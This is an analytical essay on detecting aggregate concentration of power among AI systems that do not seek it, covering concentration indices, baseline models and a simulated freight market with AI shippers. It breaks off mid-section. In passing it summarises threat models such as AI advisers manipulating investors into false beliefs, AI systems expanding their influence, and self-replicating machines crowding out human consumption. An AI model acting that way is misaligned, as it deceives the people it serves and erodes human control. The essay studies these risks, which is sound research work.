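# Detecting Concentration of Power Among AI Systems When None of Them Seeks It

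## What it means for power to concentrate when no system seeks it

Aggregate concentration is a rise in the share of computing power, capital or influence held by a few firms, a few AI models, or AI systems as a class, whether or not anyone intended it. Much of the literature on AI and power concerns systems that try to gain power for themselves, but concentration can happen without such a system. Suppose fifty firms of equal size all buy the same component, and ten suppliers sell it at similar prices. At first a purchasing manager at each firm picks the supplier. The managers have different habits and contacts, and each supplier ends up with five customers. Then every firm hands the choice to an AI agent, a language model that can search catalogues, compare offers and place orders on its own. The agents read the same listings and weigh price, delivery time and reviews in much the same way.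 A year later one supplier has 32 of the fifty contracts and the other nine have two each.

Probably nobody inside the fifty firms would notice a problem. Each agent did an ordinary job, perhaps better than the manager had, and an auditor who checked the agents one at a time would find fifty defensible purchases. Yet one supplier now has 64% of the orders and can pressure its customers on price. Less visibly, if the fifty agents run on only three underlying models, one developer's update could shift orders at half the firms within a week. The managers who used to know the suppliers have moved on to other work, so the firms would be slow to take the decision back. This example is invented, but in the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agreement among AI shippers was extreme on the first day, and the market's institutions determined whether it lasted.

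### Seeking power and ending up with it

Power-seeking means acting to gain resources or influence because they help with almost any goal. Money is useful both to someone who wants to cure malaria and to someone who wants to collect stamps, and much the same is true of information and of staying in operation. Philosophers call such an aim a convergent instrumental goal. It is instrumental because it serves some further end, and convergent because agents with very different ends would all have reason to adopt it. AI safety researchers fear that a capable enough AI agent would pursue power for this reason and come into conflict with people in doing so.

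In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) states the idea precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy yields a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Because the agent's goals are unknown, Tarsney draws them at random, favouring no outcome in advance, and asks how likely the agent is to pursue the more powerful position.

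How likely the random agent is to choose the wider position depends on what "wider" means. If one position offers every lottery that the other offers and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the other's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the agent will almost certainly choose it. But real options seldom nest like this, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. An agent that is content with anything except one bad outcome does better with the first option, which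 makes success certain instead of five in six. An agent that cares about a single outcome does better with the second, which gives it a chance of one in two instead of one in three. Without some knowledge of the agent's goals, ranking one option as more powerful won't predict which it chooses.

Tarsney concludes that the prediction that agents will seek power by default is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may be rather uninformative about agents in a world of many powerful parties, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other things worth having. Gallow and Thorstad, two philosophers Tarsney is replying to, are even more doubtful and find no good general argument for the prediction.

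A purchasing agent with a budget and a list of approved suppliers is far from having absolute power, so the theory gives almost no reason to expect it to seek power. In the fifty-firm story, none of the agents does. All fifty would therefore pass tests that check one system at a time for power-seeking, and the market would still have shifted. Nor can we infer power-seeking from a rise in one model's share, because the rise looks the same in the data whether or not the model sought it.

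Power can also shift through the help that models give to people. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 language models thousands of requests from users who wanted to gain power, take it from someone, or see someone else lose it. They note that small biases in whom the models help, repeated over enough conversations, could change the distribution of power "even without intent". The raw biases between the American and Chinese sides were small, at most 1.7 percentage points in refusal rates. The models showed a larger bias against AI systems. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled on requests that would shift power, but rose by a factor of only 1.4 on control requests that would not. Unplanned shifts in power may therefore not always favour AI systems.

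"No power-seeking agent" is a claim about the AI systems, not about the firms that build, sell and deploy them. Suppliers want orders, model developers want customers, and both openly pursue profit and market share. A firm that sets out to corner a market with obedient AI tools is seeking power, as some firms did before AI.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that ordinary automation could cause people to lose influence. It claims that large institutions have served human interests, roughly and with terrible exceptions, partly because of voting and consumer demand and partly because economies and governments have run on human labour and thinking. Whoever was in charge therefore had to keep people fed, trained and more or less willing. AI that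 does the same work at lower cost removes that need. In one of the paper's examples, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have a say. The same state could use AI to influence culture and opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against the change.

*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the argument that competition pushes people to hand power to AI systems. In this account, the first to adopt AI lose no power. A financial firm's trading system beats its human rivals, a politician's AI adviser wins an election, and their competitors follow. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's strategy and the share price falls. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Trouble in one domain spreads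 to others, since rich economic actors have always influenced governments. No AI system deceives anyone or disobeys an instruction at any stage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Parts of this are older. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that goes "out with a whimper" because machine learning is better at goals one can measure than at goals one cannot. It can reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and it can increase someone's wealth on paper more easily than that person's effective control over resources. In Christiano's story investors go on owning shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that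 they have an impact on the world. For anyone who hopes to detect the process this is an awkward example, because the ownership records would show no change. Christiano also doubts that there would be any one moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. (The second half of the essay, about AI systems that do try to expand their influence, belongs with power-seeking.)

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) focuses on the process rather than the agents. Companies adopt software that automates management, those that hold back fall behind, and the automated companies trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs no input from outside. The outcome is the same when Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up instead of dropping out. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic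 process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others carry on if one walker is distracted and it hardly matters who is in front. Competitive pressure to produce keeps the companies on course. On this view, fixing one company or one model would do little, because another would take over its role. Critch adds that antitrust law based on harm to consumers would be hard to apply, because the production web sells excellent goods at very low prices.

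All three are arguments about mechanisms that use invented cases. They give reasons to look for a trend and some idea of where to look, but they contain no measurements of one.

### Who would end up holding it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most thorough objection, accepting much of the mechanism but disputing where it leads. If human labour loses its value, people stop earning wages, but those who own capital still own it. Income that once went to workers would go to the human owners of companies, chips and land. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, cheap copying might drive those wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and governments could tax whatever was left. Economic power would be severely concentrated and most people would lose out, but some humans would still hold power. The essay makes the same point about politics. A few dozen people run the leading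 states and AI companies. If their AI systems are truthful and do as they are told, these people will hear well in advance that they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The essay estimates that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite technically aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

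This seems right about ownership, at least as a reply to the argument as people usually summarise it. For people who earn no wages to end up owning nothing, AI systems would also have to either acquire property of their own or manage human property so badly that owning it means little. The second possibility is Christiano's example of the investor with flattering advisers, and as the essay notes, it requires AI that is somewhat misaligned. The essay also casts doubt on whether this partial misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime.

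Part of the remaining disagreement is about coordination. If several states in an arms race each had a perfectly loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might find a treaty that human negotiators missed. Or they might find cleverer threats and commitments that leave the states no better off. Nobody has good evidence yet on whether collective problems get easier or harder when all the parties become more capable together.

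The essay also objects that handing decisions to AI may be a good thing, because people are often selfish or incompetent and a well-aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. Its other objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. This is fair, but it assumes that somebody can see the problem while it is still gradual. The essay concedes that the argument is much more convincing as an account of what amounts to aggregate concentration, in which most people lose influence while the owners of capital and the controllers of AI keep theirs through markets and competition, without anyone seizing anything.

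*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a different, sociological objection, that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people who felt threatened by a technology have organised, resisted, or reinterpreted what it was for, and governments have sometimes changed course in response. Scenarios in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition leave out these responses. I think this is a strong objection to extrapolating such trends but a weak one to measuring them.

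 If resistance can bend a trend, someone still has to record the trend and the bend.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The dispute over who ends up with power is partly about which data to watch. If *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is right, ownership data should show most of what happens, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, owners could gradually lose control while ownership looks stable.

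Firm concentration is how much of a market or resource its largest companies hold. In the fifty-firm story, one supplier holds 64% of the orders. AI could increase firm concentration in fairly ordinary economic ways, one of which Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) describe in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Anyone can copy information almost for free, so competition pushes its price towards zero and the people who produce it earn little. Companies large enough to gather and exploit the information capture its value instead, and AI makes it easier to exploit. This argument is based on economic theory, not measured shares, and concerns only companies.

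Shared-model concentration measures how much of the decision-making in nominally separate firms runs on the same few AI models. It can be high even in an industry with no large firm. The extreme case is algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms and their choices coincide. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is better than every alternative the firms have, because its errors affect all of them together. In a later, more sceptical paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere, and think that considerations of agency count both for and against monoculture. A high figure therefore shows dependence, but whether that dependence does harm needs a separate argument.

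Delegation is letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, a decision that a person used to make. The second kind is harder to identify, because a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it still appears in the records as the person who decided. Such cases may be common for some time, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Delegation does not always disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A firm that delegates purchasing, for example, gives up more if it could not go back to human purchasing the next month.

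Most available data measure concentration among firms. Companies publish revenues and analysts estimate market shares, but purchase orders seldom record which model chose the supplier or whether a person reviewed the choice. Kulveit and colleagues want metrics of human and AI influence, which market shares do not provide, even when they cover AI companies.

### Putting numbers on the fifty firms

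All the usual measures of concentration start from shares. If holder *i* has an amount xᵢ of something and the total is X, its share is

sᵢ = xᵢ / X

and the shares of all *n* holders add up to 1. This builds in an assumption. One holder's share can rise only if another's falls, whereas power in Tarsney's sense need not work that way: among friends who would all defer to anyone's choice of pizza, each has complete power over the toppings. Shares suit orders, chips and money better than they suit influence.

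The top-*k* share is the sum of the *k* largest shares. It is easy to read and ignores everything below the cut-off. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, uses every holder and gives large ones extra weight:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It runs from near 0, with many equal holders, to 1, with a single holder. It is also the chance that two units drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same holder. Competition authorities often work in percentages, which turns an index of 0.38 into 3,800. The effective number is

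N = 1 / HHI

and gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the holders. With the shares in order from smallest to largest,

G = (2/n) × (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ) − (n + 1)/n

which is 0 when all are equal and approaches 1 when one of many holders has everything.

Fifty equal firms each have a share of 0.02, so their HHI is 50 × 0.02² = 0.02 and their effective number is 50. Suppose their purchasing decisions now run on three models with shares of 50, 30 and 20%. The HHI over models is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, an effective number of about 2.6, even though no firm has changed size or merged.

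| Measure | The 50 buyers | The 3 models | The 10 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 2% | 50% | 64% |
| Top-3 share | 6% | 100% | 72% |
| HHI | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Effective number | 50 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The Gini coefficient for the models is misleadingly low. It measures how equal the shares are, so three models with fairly similar shares score low even though there are only three. It also depends on which models are counted. Adding seven models that nobody uses raises it from 0.20 to 0.76, while the HHI stays at 0.38. The HHI is the better measure of dependence on a few models. The Gini coefficient is better suited to income or wealth, where the population is large and its membership is clear.

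The fraction *d* of decisions that are delegated is enough to measure delegation, but delegation changes what the model shares mean. If each firm delegates the same fraction of its purchases and its own staff decide the rest independently of other firms, the HHI over all decision-makers, human or machine, is 0.38*d*² + 0.02(1 − *d*)².

| Purchases delegated | Largest model's share of all purchases | Effective number of deciders |
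|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50 |
| 20% | 10% | 36 |
| 40% | 20% | 15 |
| 80% | 40% | 4.1 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.6 |

Most of the fall in the effective number of deciders comes early. At 40% delegation, people still make most purchases, but the number has already dropped by more than two thirds.

Real usage can be just as lopsided. Martorell and colleagues weighted 24 models by a month of requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models. The effective number of models was 5.3, and one model had 40% of the weight. They chose the 24 to balance American and Chinese developers, so these figures describe their sample and not the market.

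Even a correct effective number can overstate variety, because different models may make the same mistakes. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, analyses this problem for farms that take advice from a handful of models. Each recommendation contains an error peculiar to the farm and an error common to all users of the model. The farm-level errors average out as the number of farms grows, but the common errors remain, and the damage from them is proportional to the HHI if the models are equally accurate and err independently. If the common errors of any two models have a correlation κ, (1 − κ)HHI + κ replaces the HHI. For the fifty firms, a correlation of 0.5 raises 0.38 to 0.69 and lowers the effective number from 2.6 to about 1.4. In Belgaid's calibration to five Moroccan cereal systems, spreading farms across models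 cut the modelled loss by 11 to 42% with independent errors, by 1 to 16% at a correlation of 0.5, and by almost nothing at 0.95. Belgaid assumed these correlations. Estimating them would take repeated observations of each model's errors across regions, seasons or training runs, because they cannot be inferred from adoption shares.

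## Mathematical models: concentration from chance, feedback and shared rules

To judge whether an HHI of 0.42 is alarming, we need to know how concentrated a market would become if nobody in it were seeking power. A baseline model, which is a simple model without strategy or intent, shows how much concentration chance and market rules produce on their own. Physicists, computer scientists and economists have built several such models for other purposes. The agents in these models toss coins, copy one another or take the best advice available, and concentration often follows. The models differ in what causes the concentration and what would stop it.

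### Fair trades that still concentrate wealth

Two traders hold $50 each. They stake 20% of the poorer trader's wealth on a fair coin, so the first toss moves $10 and leaves them with $60 and $40. The next stake is 20% of $40, or $8. If the loser of the first toss wins the second, the traders hold $52 and $48, even though each has won once and lost once.

This is the yard-sale model, which Anirban Chakraborti introduced in 2002. The asymmetry comes from multiplication. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, Bruce Boghosian, a mathematician at Tufts University, explains it with a casino game. A player puts $100 on the table and tosses a coin repeatedly. Each head adds 20% to the money on the table, and each tail removes 17%. The average gain on the first toss is $1.50, which is half of $20 minus half of $17. But one win and one loss, in either order, multiply the money by 1.2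 × 0.83 = 0.996, so after five wins and five losses the player has $98.02.

| Tosses | Average over all players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $103.02 | $99.60 |
| 10 | $116.05 | $98.02 |
| 100 | $443 | $82 |
| 1,000 | $292 million | $13 |

Both columns are correct. A tiny number of players with long winning streaks hold up the average, while the typical player slowly goes broke.

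In the yard-sale model the total is fixed, so a lucky trader's gains come from the others. Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, prove that one trader almost surely ends up with everything, and their proof runs through the HHI. Let the poorer trader have share *a*, the richer share *b*, and let the stake be *w*. After the toss the shares are either *a* + *w* and *b* − *w*, or *a* − *w* and *b* + *w*. Squaring the shares and averaging over the two outcomes gives

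a² + b² + 2w²

so every trade raises the expected HHI by 2w². The HHI cannot exceed 1, which means that the stakes must eventually shrink to nothing. Since each stake is a fraction of the poorer trader's wealth, that happens only when all traders but one have nearly nothing left to stake.

A trader's chance of ending up with everything equals the trader's starting share, so fifty equal firms would each have a 2% chance. Always staking a smaller fraction does not change that chance. *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq, 2014) proves a related result, that the Gini coefficient never falls in very large populations.

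On average, a single trade barely changes concentration. If each trade between two of the fifty firms stakes 20% of the poorer firm's wealth, the first trade raises the expected HHI from 0.02 to 0.020032. But the speed of concentration depends on how often the firms trade, and software can trade far more often than people can. If the same firms traded ten times as often, the model would reach the same concentration in a tenth of the time, and an annual tax would have to offset ten times as many trades.

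If the traders stake a fraction of the loser's wealth instead of the poorer trader's, wealth no longer concentrates. The distribution settles into a stable shape because rich traders lose large sums when they lose. But *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) points out that no profit-seeking agent would accept those terms from someone poorer. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, note that if agents could refuse to trade under this rule, trade would stop as soon as their wealth differed. Rich and poor traders would both agree to the yard-sale stake, which does concentrate wealth.

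Redistribution prevents any one agent from ending up with all the wealth. Suppose that after each trade every agent pays a fraction χ of its wealth into a pot, and the *N* agents split the pot equally. Every agent then always holds at least χ/N of the total. Börgers and Greengard note that this works however small χ is. But the guarantee is weak. With fifty agents and a tax of 0.1% per trade, one agent could still hold 99.9% of the wealth.

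Boghosian's group obtained a sharper result by also giving the richer trader an edge of strength ζ in the coin toss, to represent cheaper loans and better advice. If redistribution χ is at least as strong as ζ, no oligarchy forms. If ζ is larger, a vanishingly small fraction of the population holds a share 1 − χ/ζ of all wealth. With ζ at 0.05 and χ at 0.04, that share is a fifth. The group's best fit to American household wealth in 2016 had ζ at 0.050 and χ at 0.036, which is in the oligarchic range.

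Biasing the coin toward the poorer trader also prevents condensation, but the bias has to be fairly large. Under a formula that Greenberg and Gao report, when traders stake 20% of the poorer one's wealth, the poorer trader must win just over 55% of the time. In one variant that they review, new wealth enters the economy at every step, but the distribution stays stable only if poorer agents get more than their proportional share of it.

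### Copying earlier buyers

Customers can pile up for a different reason, which is that buyers copy earlier buyers. Take ten suppliers with one customer each. A new buyer picks an earlier buyer at random and uses the same supplier. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose any of the ten, but whichever supplier it picks now has two customers out of eleven, and so twice the chance of any rival when the next buyer arrives. In symbols, supplier *i* with kᵢ customers attracts the next one with probability

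Π(i) = kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

This rule is preferential attachment. After forty newcomers have brought the total to fifty buyers, the expected HHI over suppliers is 0.165, an effective number of about 6 suppliers. If buyers keep arriving forever, the shares settle down and the largest averages 29%, though which supplier gets it depends on early luck.

In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, Barabási and Albert combined the rule with steady entry, so that new sites keep joining a network and link to existing sites in proportion to the links those sites already have. The number of sites with *k* links then falls off roughly as 1/k³, so sites with 200 links are about an eighth as common as sites with 100. This distribution is called heavy-tailed because it declines slowly compared with a bell curve, under which very large sites would practically never occur.

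A heavy tail is easy to mistake for concentration. If each new site brings one link, the total number of links grows in proportion to the number of sites, while an old site's links grow only with the square root of that number. Once there are 10,000 sites, the oldest has on the order of 100 of the network's 10,000 links. It has far more links than a typical site, but its share is only about 1% and falling. Entry keeps the HHI low in this model even though sites with more links attract more new ones. In the version with ten suppliers and no entry, the leader's share does not shrink toward zero.

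Concentration also depends on how strongly popularity attracts new connections. Suppose a supplier with k connections attracts new ones in proportion to k^γ, so that γ = 1 is the proportional rule. According to *Parallel Dynamics and Computational Complexity of Network Growth Models*, the largest site stays small when γ is below 1, because its links grow only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the network's size. When γ is above 1, a single site ends up with almost all the connections. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* calls this outcome "winner take all" and shows that when γ is above 2, there is some chance that the first site gets every link. Always choosing the listing with the most reviews is a more extreme rule still, because any lead then determines every later choice.

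Physical and commercial limits lower γ. If a popular supplier raises its price or delivers later as its orders grow, each extra customer makes it less attractive to the next. Buyers who sometimes ignore popularity have a similar effect. In *Sublinear but Never Superlinear Preferential Attachment by Local Network Growth* (2012), giving every site a fixed appeal λ on top of its popularity steepens the tail from 1/k^3 to 1/k^(3+λ).

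If limited capacity prevents any supplier from serving more than a share *c* of the market, the HHI cannot exceed *c*, because each squared share is at most *c* times that share and the shares add up to 1. For example, if there are ten suppliers and each can handle at most ten of the fifty contracts, the HHI cannot exceed 0.2, whatever the buyers' agents prefer. Software suppliers seldom face such a limit, although the computing power they run on can impose one.

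### A better algorithm that everyone shares

Buyers who never see one another's choices can still make the same choice if they take the same advice. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model this with two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

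A small case shows what can go wrong. There are three candidates. One is good and the other two are worth nothing to either firm, though one of these is slightly better than the other. For the firms' own evaluators, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. For the algorithm the factor is 2.2 instead of 2. (Statisticians call this the Mallows model, and it is one of the types of ranking error that Kleinberg and Raghavan study.) An evaluator then puts the good candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.2% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate depends on what both firms use:

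| This firm uses | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| The algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and each hires the good candidate 43.8% of the time. If both had kept their less accurate evaluators, each would have hired her 44.2% of the time. When the shared algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her, but with separate rankings the second firm often catches the first firm's mistake. As a result, she goes unhired 12.4% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% without it.

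The loss occurs only when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.13 and 2.31. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, so the two firms never both adopt it. Above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a range like this exists for any accuracy of the firms' own evaluators if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top choice in either ranking is better on average than that ranking's second choice. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

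Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but they can fail under other kinds of error. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard way to generate noisy rankings, sharing an algorithm has no effect, and a firm should use the best ranking it can get. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan computed are also small. Total welfare falls by about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in a case with three firms each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

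*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. Under selfish choice, some of the candidates hired in the best arrangement would already have gone to an earlier firm. If those candidates make up at least half the best total, the selfish outcome already includes that half. Otherwise, at least half the value was still available when each firm's turn came, and each firm could have hired its part by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. In equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be doing at least that well.

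The bound requires every source of advice to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If advice can violate this condition without limit, there is no bound. In this model, the harm from a shared algorithm is therefore limited if the algorithm is only noisy, but can be large if it is systematically biased.

Firm concentration does not change, because the two firms hire one person each before and after. But the HHI over sources of advice rises from 0.5 to 1, and the vendor gains the whole market by selling a better ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan remark that the effect may be hard to notice while it is happening, since no sudden failure draws attention to it.

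The model leaves out some things that would slow adoption. In it, candidates accept the first offer they get, so firms that chase the same person waste no time. Hedden and Raghavan note that in a real hiring market, shared rankings could cause congestion, with searches failing as firms herd around the same candidates, which gives firms a reason to look elsewhere. They also describe a technical remedy in which many different algorithms are combined into one that all the firms use. The combined algorithm can perform at least as well as the separate ones, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice. Decisions might then improve even though they would all depend on a single system.

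### Income that follows capital

The models so far concentrate wealth, customers or advice within one group of similar holders. A change in what the economy pays for can also shift income from one group to another. In a standard growth model, firms produce goods with capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour, and each earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. Write K/L for the amount of capital per worker relative to today, and *a* for capital's share of income today. Then

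capital income / labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can take the place of people. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise their capital per worker by σ%. Everything turns on whether σ is above or below 1. Starting from a capital share of 40%:

| σ | Capital's share after K/L grows tenfold | After it grows a hundredfold |
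|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | 17% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 2 | 68% | 87% |

When machines substitute easily for people, accumulating more machines raises the share of income that goes to their owners, even if no owner behaves any differently. How much this concentrates income among people depends on who the owners are. Suppose the richest tenth of households own 70% of capital and earn 25% of wages. If capital receives 40% of all income, these households get 43% of the total, and if capital receives 76%, they get 59%. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, the same change would not concentrate income. Measuring the concentration therefore requires ownership records as well as labour-share statistics.

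The key assumption is that σ is above 1 for the economy as a whole. The main objection is that σ may be above 1 for many single tasks but not for the whole economy. As machines make some kinds of work cheap, the work they cannot do becomes the bottleneck, and people who do it can charge more. For example, a hospital can have software that reads scans for almost nothing and still be short of nurses. With enough bottlenecks, capital's share falls as capital accumulates, as in the first row of the table. The objection weakens if AI and robots come to do nearly every task, since few bottlenecks would be left for people to fill. Past data cannot settle this, because earlier machines could not do most of what people do.

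A falling labour share also need not make workers poorer. With σ at 1.5, tenfold growth in capital per worker more than doubles the wage in this model, even as labour's share drops from 60% to 41%. Capital owners gain more than workers do, so income becomes more concentrated. Taxes on capital income and broad share ownership can offset this without slowing the machines.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises a harsher model, by Ely and Szentes (2023), which drops the assumption that output goes to human owners. In this model, AI can produce either consumer goods or copies of itself, and some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one. The mutants spread in every stable equilibrium until AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. Market prices fail to prevent this because buyers cannot perfectly tell mutants from well-behaved machines.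 If the machines could be reliably inspected, the result would no longer hold.

The two growth models are relevant to the dispute over who would end up with power. In the first, human owners collect the income, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects. In the second, owning the machines does not protect people, because the machines' output never reaches anyone.

### What a baseline can rule out

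In the fifty-firm story, one supplier ended up with 32 contracts and the other nine with two each. Simple choice rules can help us judge roughly how surprising that is.

| How fifty buyers choose among ten suppliers | Expected HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| They split the orders evenly | 0.10 | 10 |
| Each picks a supplier at random | 0.12 | 8.5 |
| Each copies a random earlier buyer, after one order per supplier | 0.17 | 6.0 |
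| Three shared models (50, 30 and 20% of buyers) each pick one supplier at random | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| The story | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Random choice splits orders unevenly because some suppliers get more by chance. Still, the index stays below roughly 0.13 about 95% of the time and almost never reaches 0.42. Proportional copying produces more variation, but it gives some supplier 32 or more of the fifty orders less than once in 4,000 tries. An investigator could reasonably reject both explanations. The freight-market experiment uses the same logic when it compares AI shippers with a floor set by random choice.

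We learn little about what did happen by rejecting a baseline. The three shared models, with no preference for any supplier, would produce almost exactly the index in the story, but they would leave at least seven suppliers without orders, whereas every supplier in the story keeps two. Buyers could produce an index of 0.42 by strongly preferring popular suppliers or by all noticing that one supplier was better. None of these explanations requires anyone to seek power, and all except the shared models could apply to human purchasing managers. A high HHI alone is therefore not evidence of intent or of AI involvement.

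The baseline also has to match the number of buyers. If only five buyers choose at random among the ten suppliers, the expected HHI is 0.28. An analyst who compared that with the even-split figure of 0.10 would mistake the effect of a small sample for concentration.

The simplest baseline for a trend in concentration is independent random growth, which the economist Robert Gibrat studied in the 1930s. Each firm's size changes by a random percentage every year, and the firms never trade, compete or copy one another. Greenberg and Gao note that this alone produces a skewed, log-normal distribution resembling the bulk of real incomes. If the casino coin sets each firm's yearly growth, the HHI of a large population of initially equal firms rises by about 3.3% a year, and the effective number of firms halves in a little over twenty years. Chance could therefore explain a similar rise that a regulator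 saw after firms adopted AI agents. The regulator would need another explanation if the rise were clearly faster than the industry's own history of growth rates predicts, or if the trend broke at the time of adoption.

A model's good fit to the data does not identify the mechanism either. Researchers often take a power law in a network as evidence of preferential attachment, according to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), although networks grown by that rule differ in other ways from random networks with the same power law. Greenberg and Gao's review describes power-law tails that come from differences in saving, trade networks, random returns on investment and rules that treat rich and poor differently, so the tail alone does not show which of these produced it.

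Boghosian's group extended the yard-sale model to include households in debt. The result, the affine wealth model, has three adjustable parameters and matches three decades of American wealth data to within a sixth of a percent. Boghosian concludes that luck matters much more than people usually think. The fit shows that a model without skill can reproduce the overall shape of the distribution, but not that real fortunes arose that way, since a model in which skill drives the growth of wealth might produce the same shape. Greenberg and Gao also report a more basic criticism, that many exchange models hold total wealth fixed while real economies constantly create and destroy it. They argue for models with more explicit economic structure.

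To tell the mechanisms apart, an investigator needs an intervention that affects only one of them. If copying drives the concentration, giving a randomly chosen supplier a few early orders should raise its later share. If a shared model drives it, replacing the model at half the firms should shift those firms' orders together and leave the other firms' orders unchanged. A supplier that leads because it is better should keep its customers in both tests.

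## Experiments in which AI agents choose the sellers

In a simulated market where language-model agents do the buying, researchers can replace the AI model at half the firms and see which orders go to different sellers. Regulators can seldom do this in a real industry. Several groups have built such markets. The experiment most relevant to concentration is the freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, by Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari of the University of Tokyo.

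### Fifty AI shippers and twenty carriers

In this market, fifty shippers each have one load to send every day for thirty days, and twenty trucking companies, or carriers, compete for the work. An AI agent chooses for each shipper. It reads each carrier's quoted price, customer rating, daily capacity and specialty score, along with a summary of the shipper's last five loads. It then names three carriers in order of preference, and the load goes to the first one that still has room that day. If all three are full, the load stays where it is and the shipper bears a delay cost. Real shippers also offer loads to carriers in ranked order.

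The agents have different instructions. Ten prioritize cost, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten a carrier whose specialty fits, while the other ten weigh everything equally. They run on three small commercial models: OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5 and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. In most runs all fifty agents use the same model, and no agent sees what the others choose. Ezaki and colleagues report 226 runs, which they call cells. Simple rules replace the language models in 100 of them, and the other 126 contain about 190,000 choices by AI agents.

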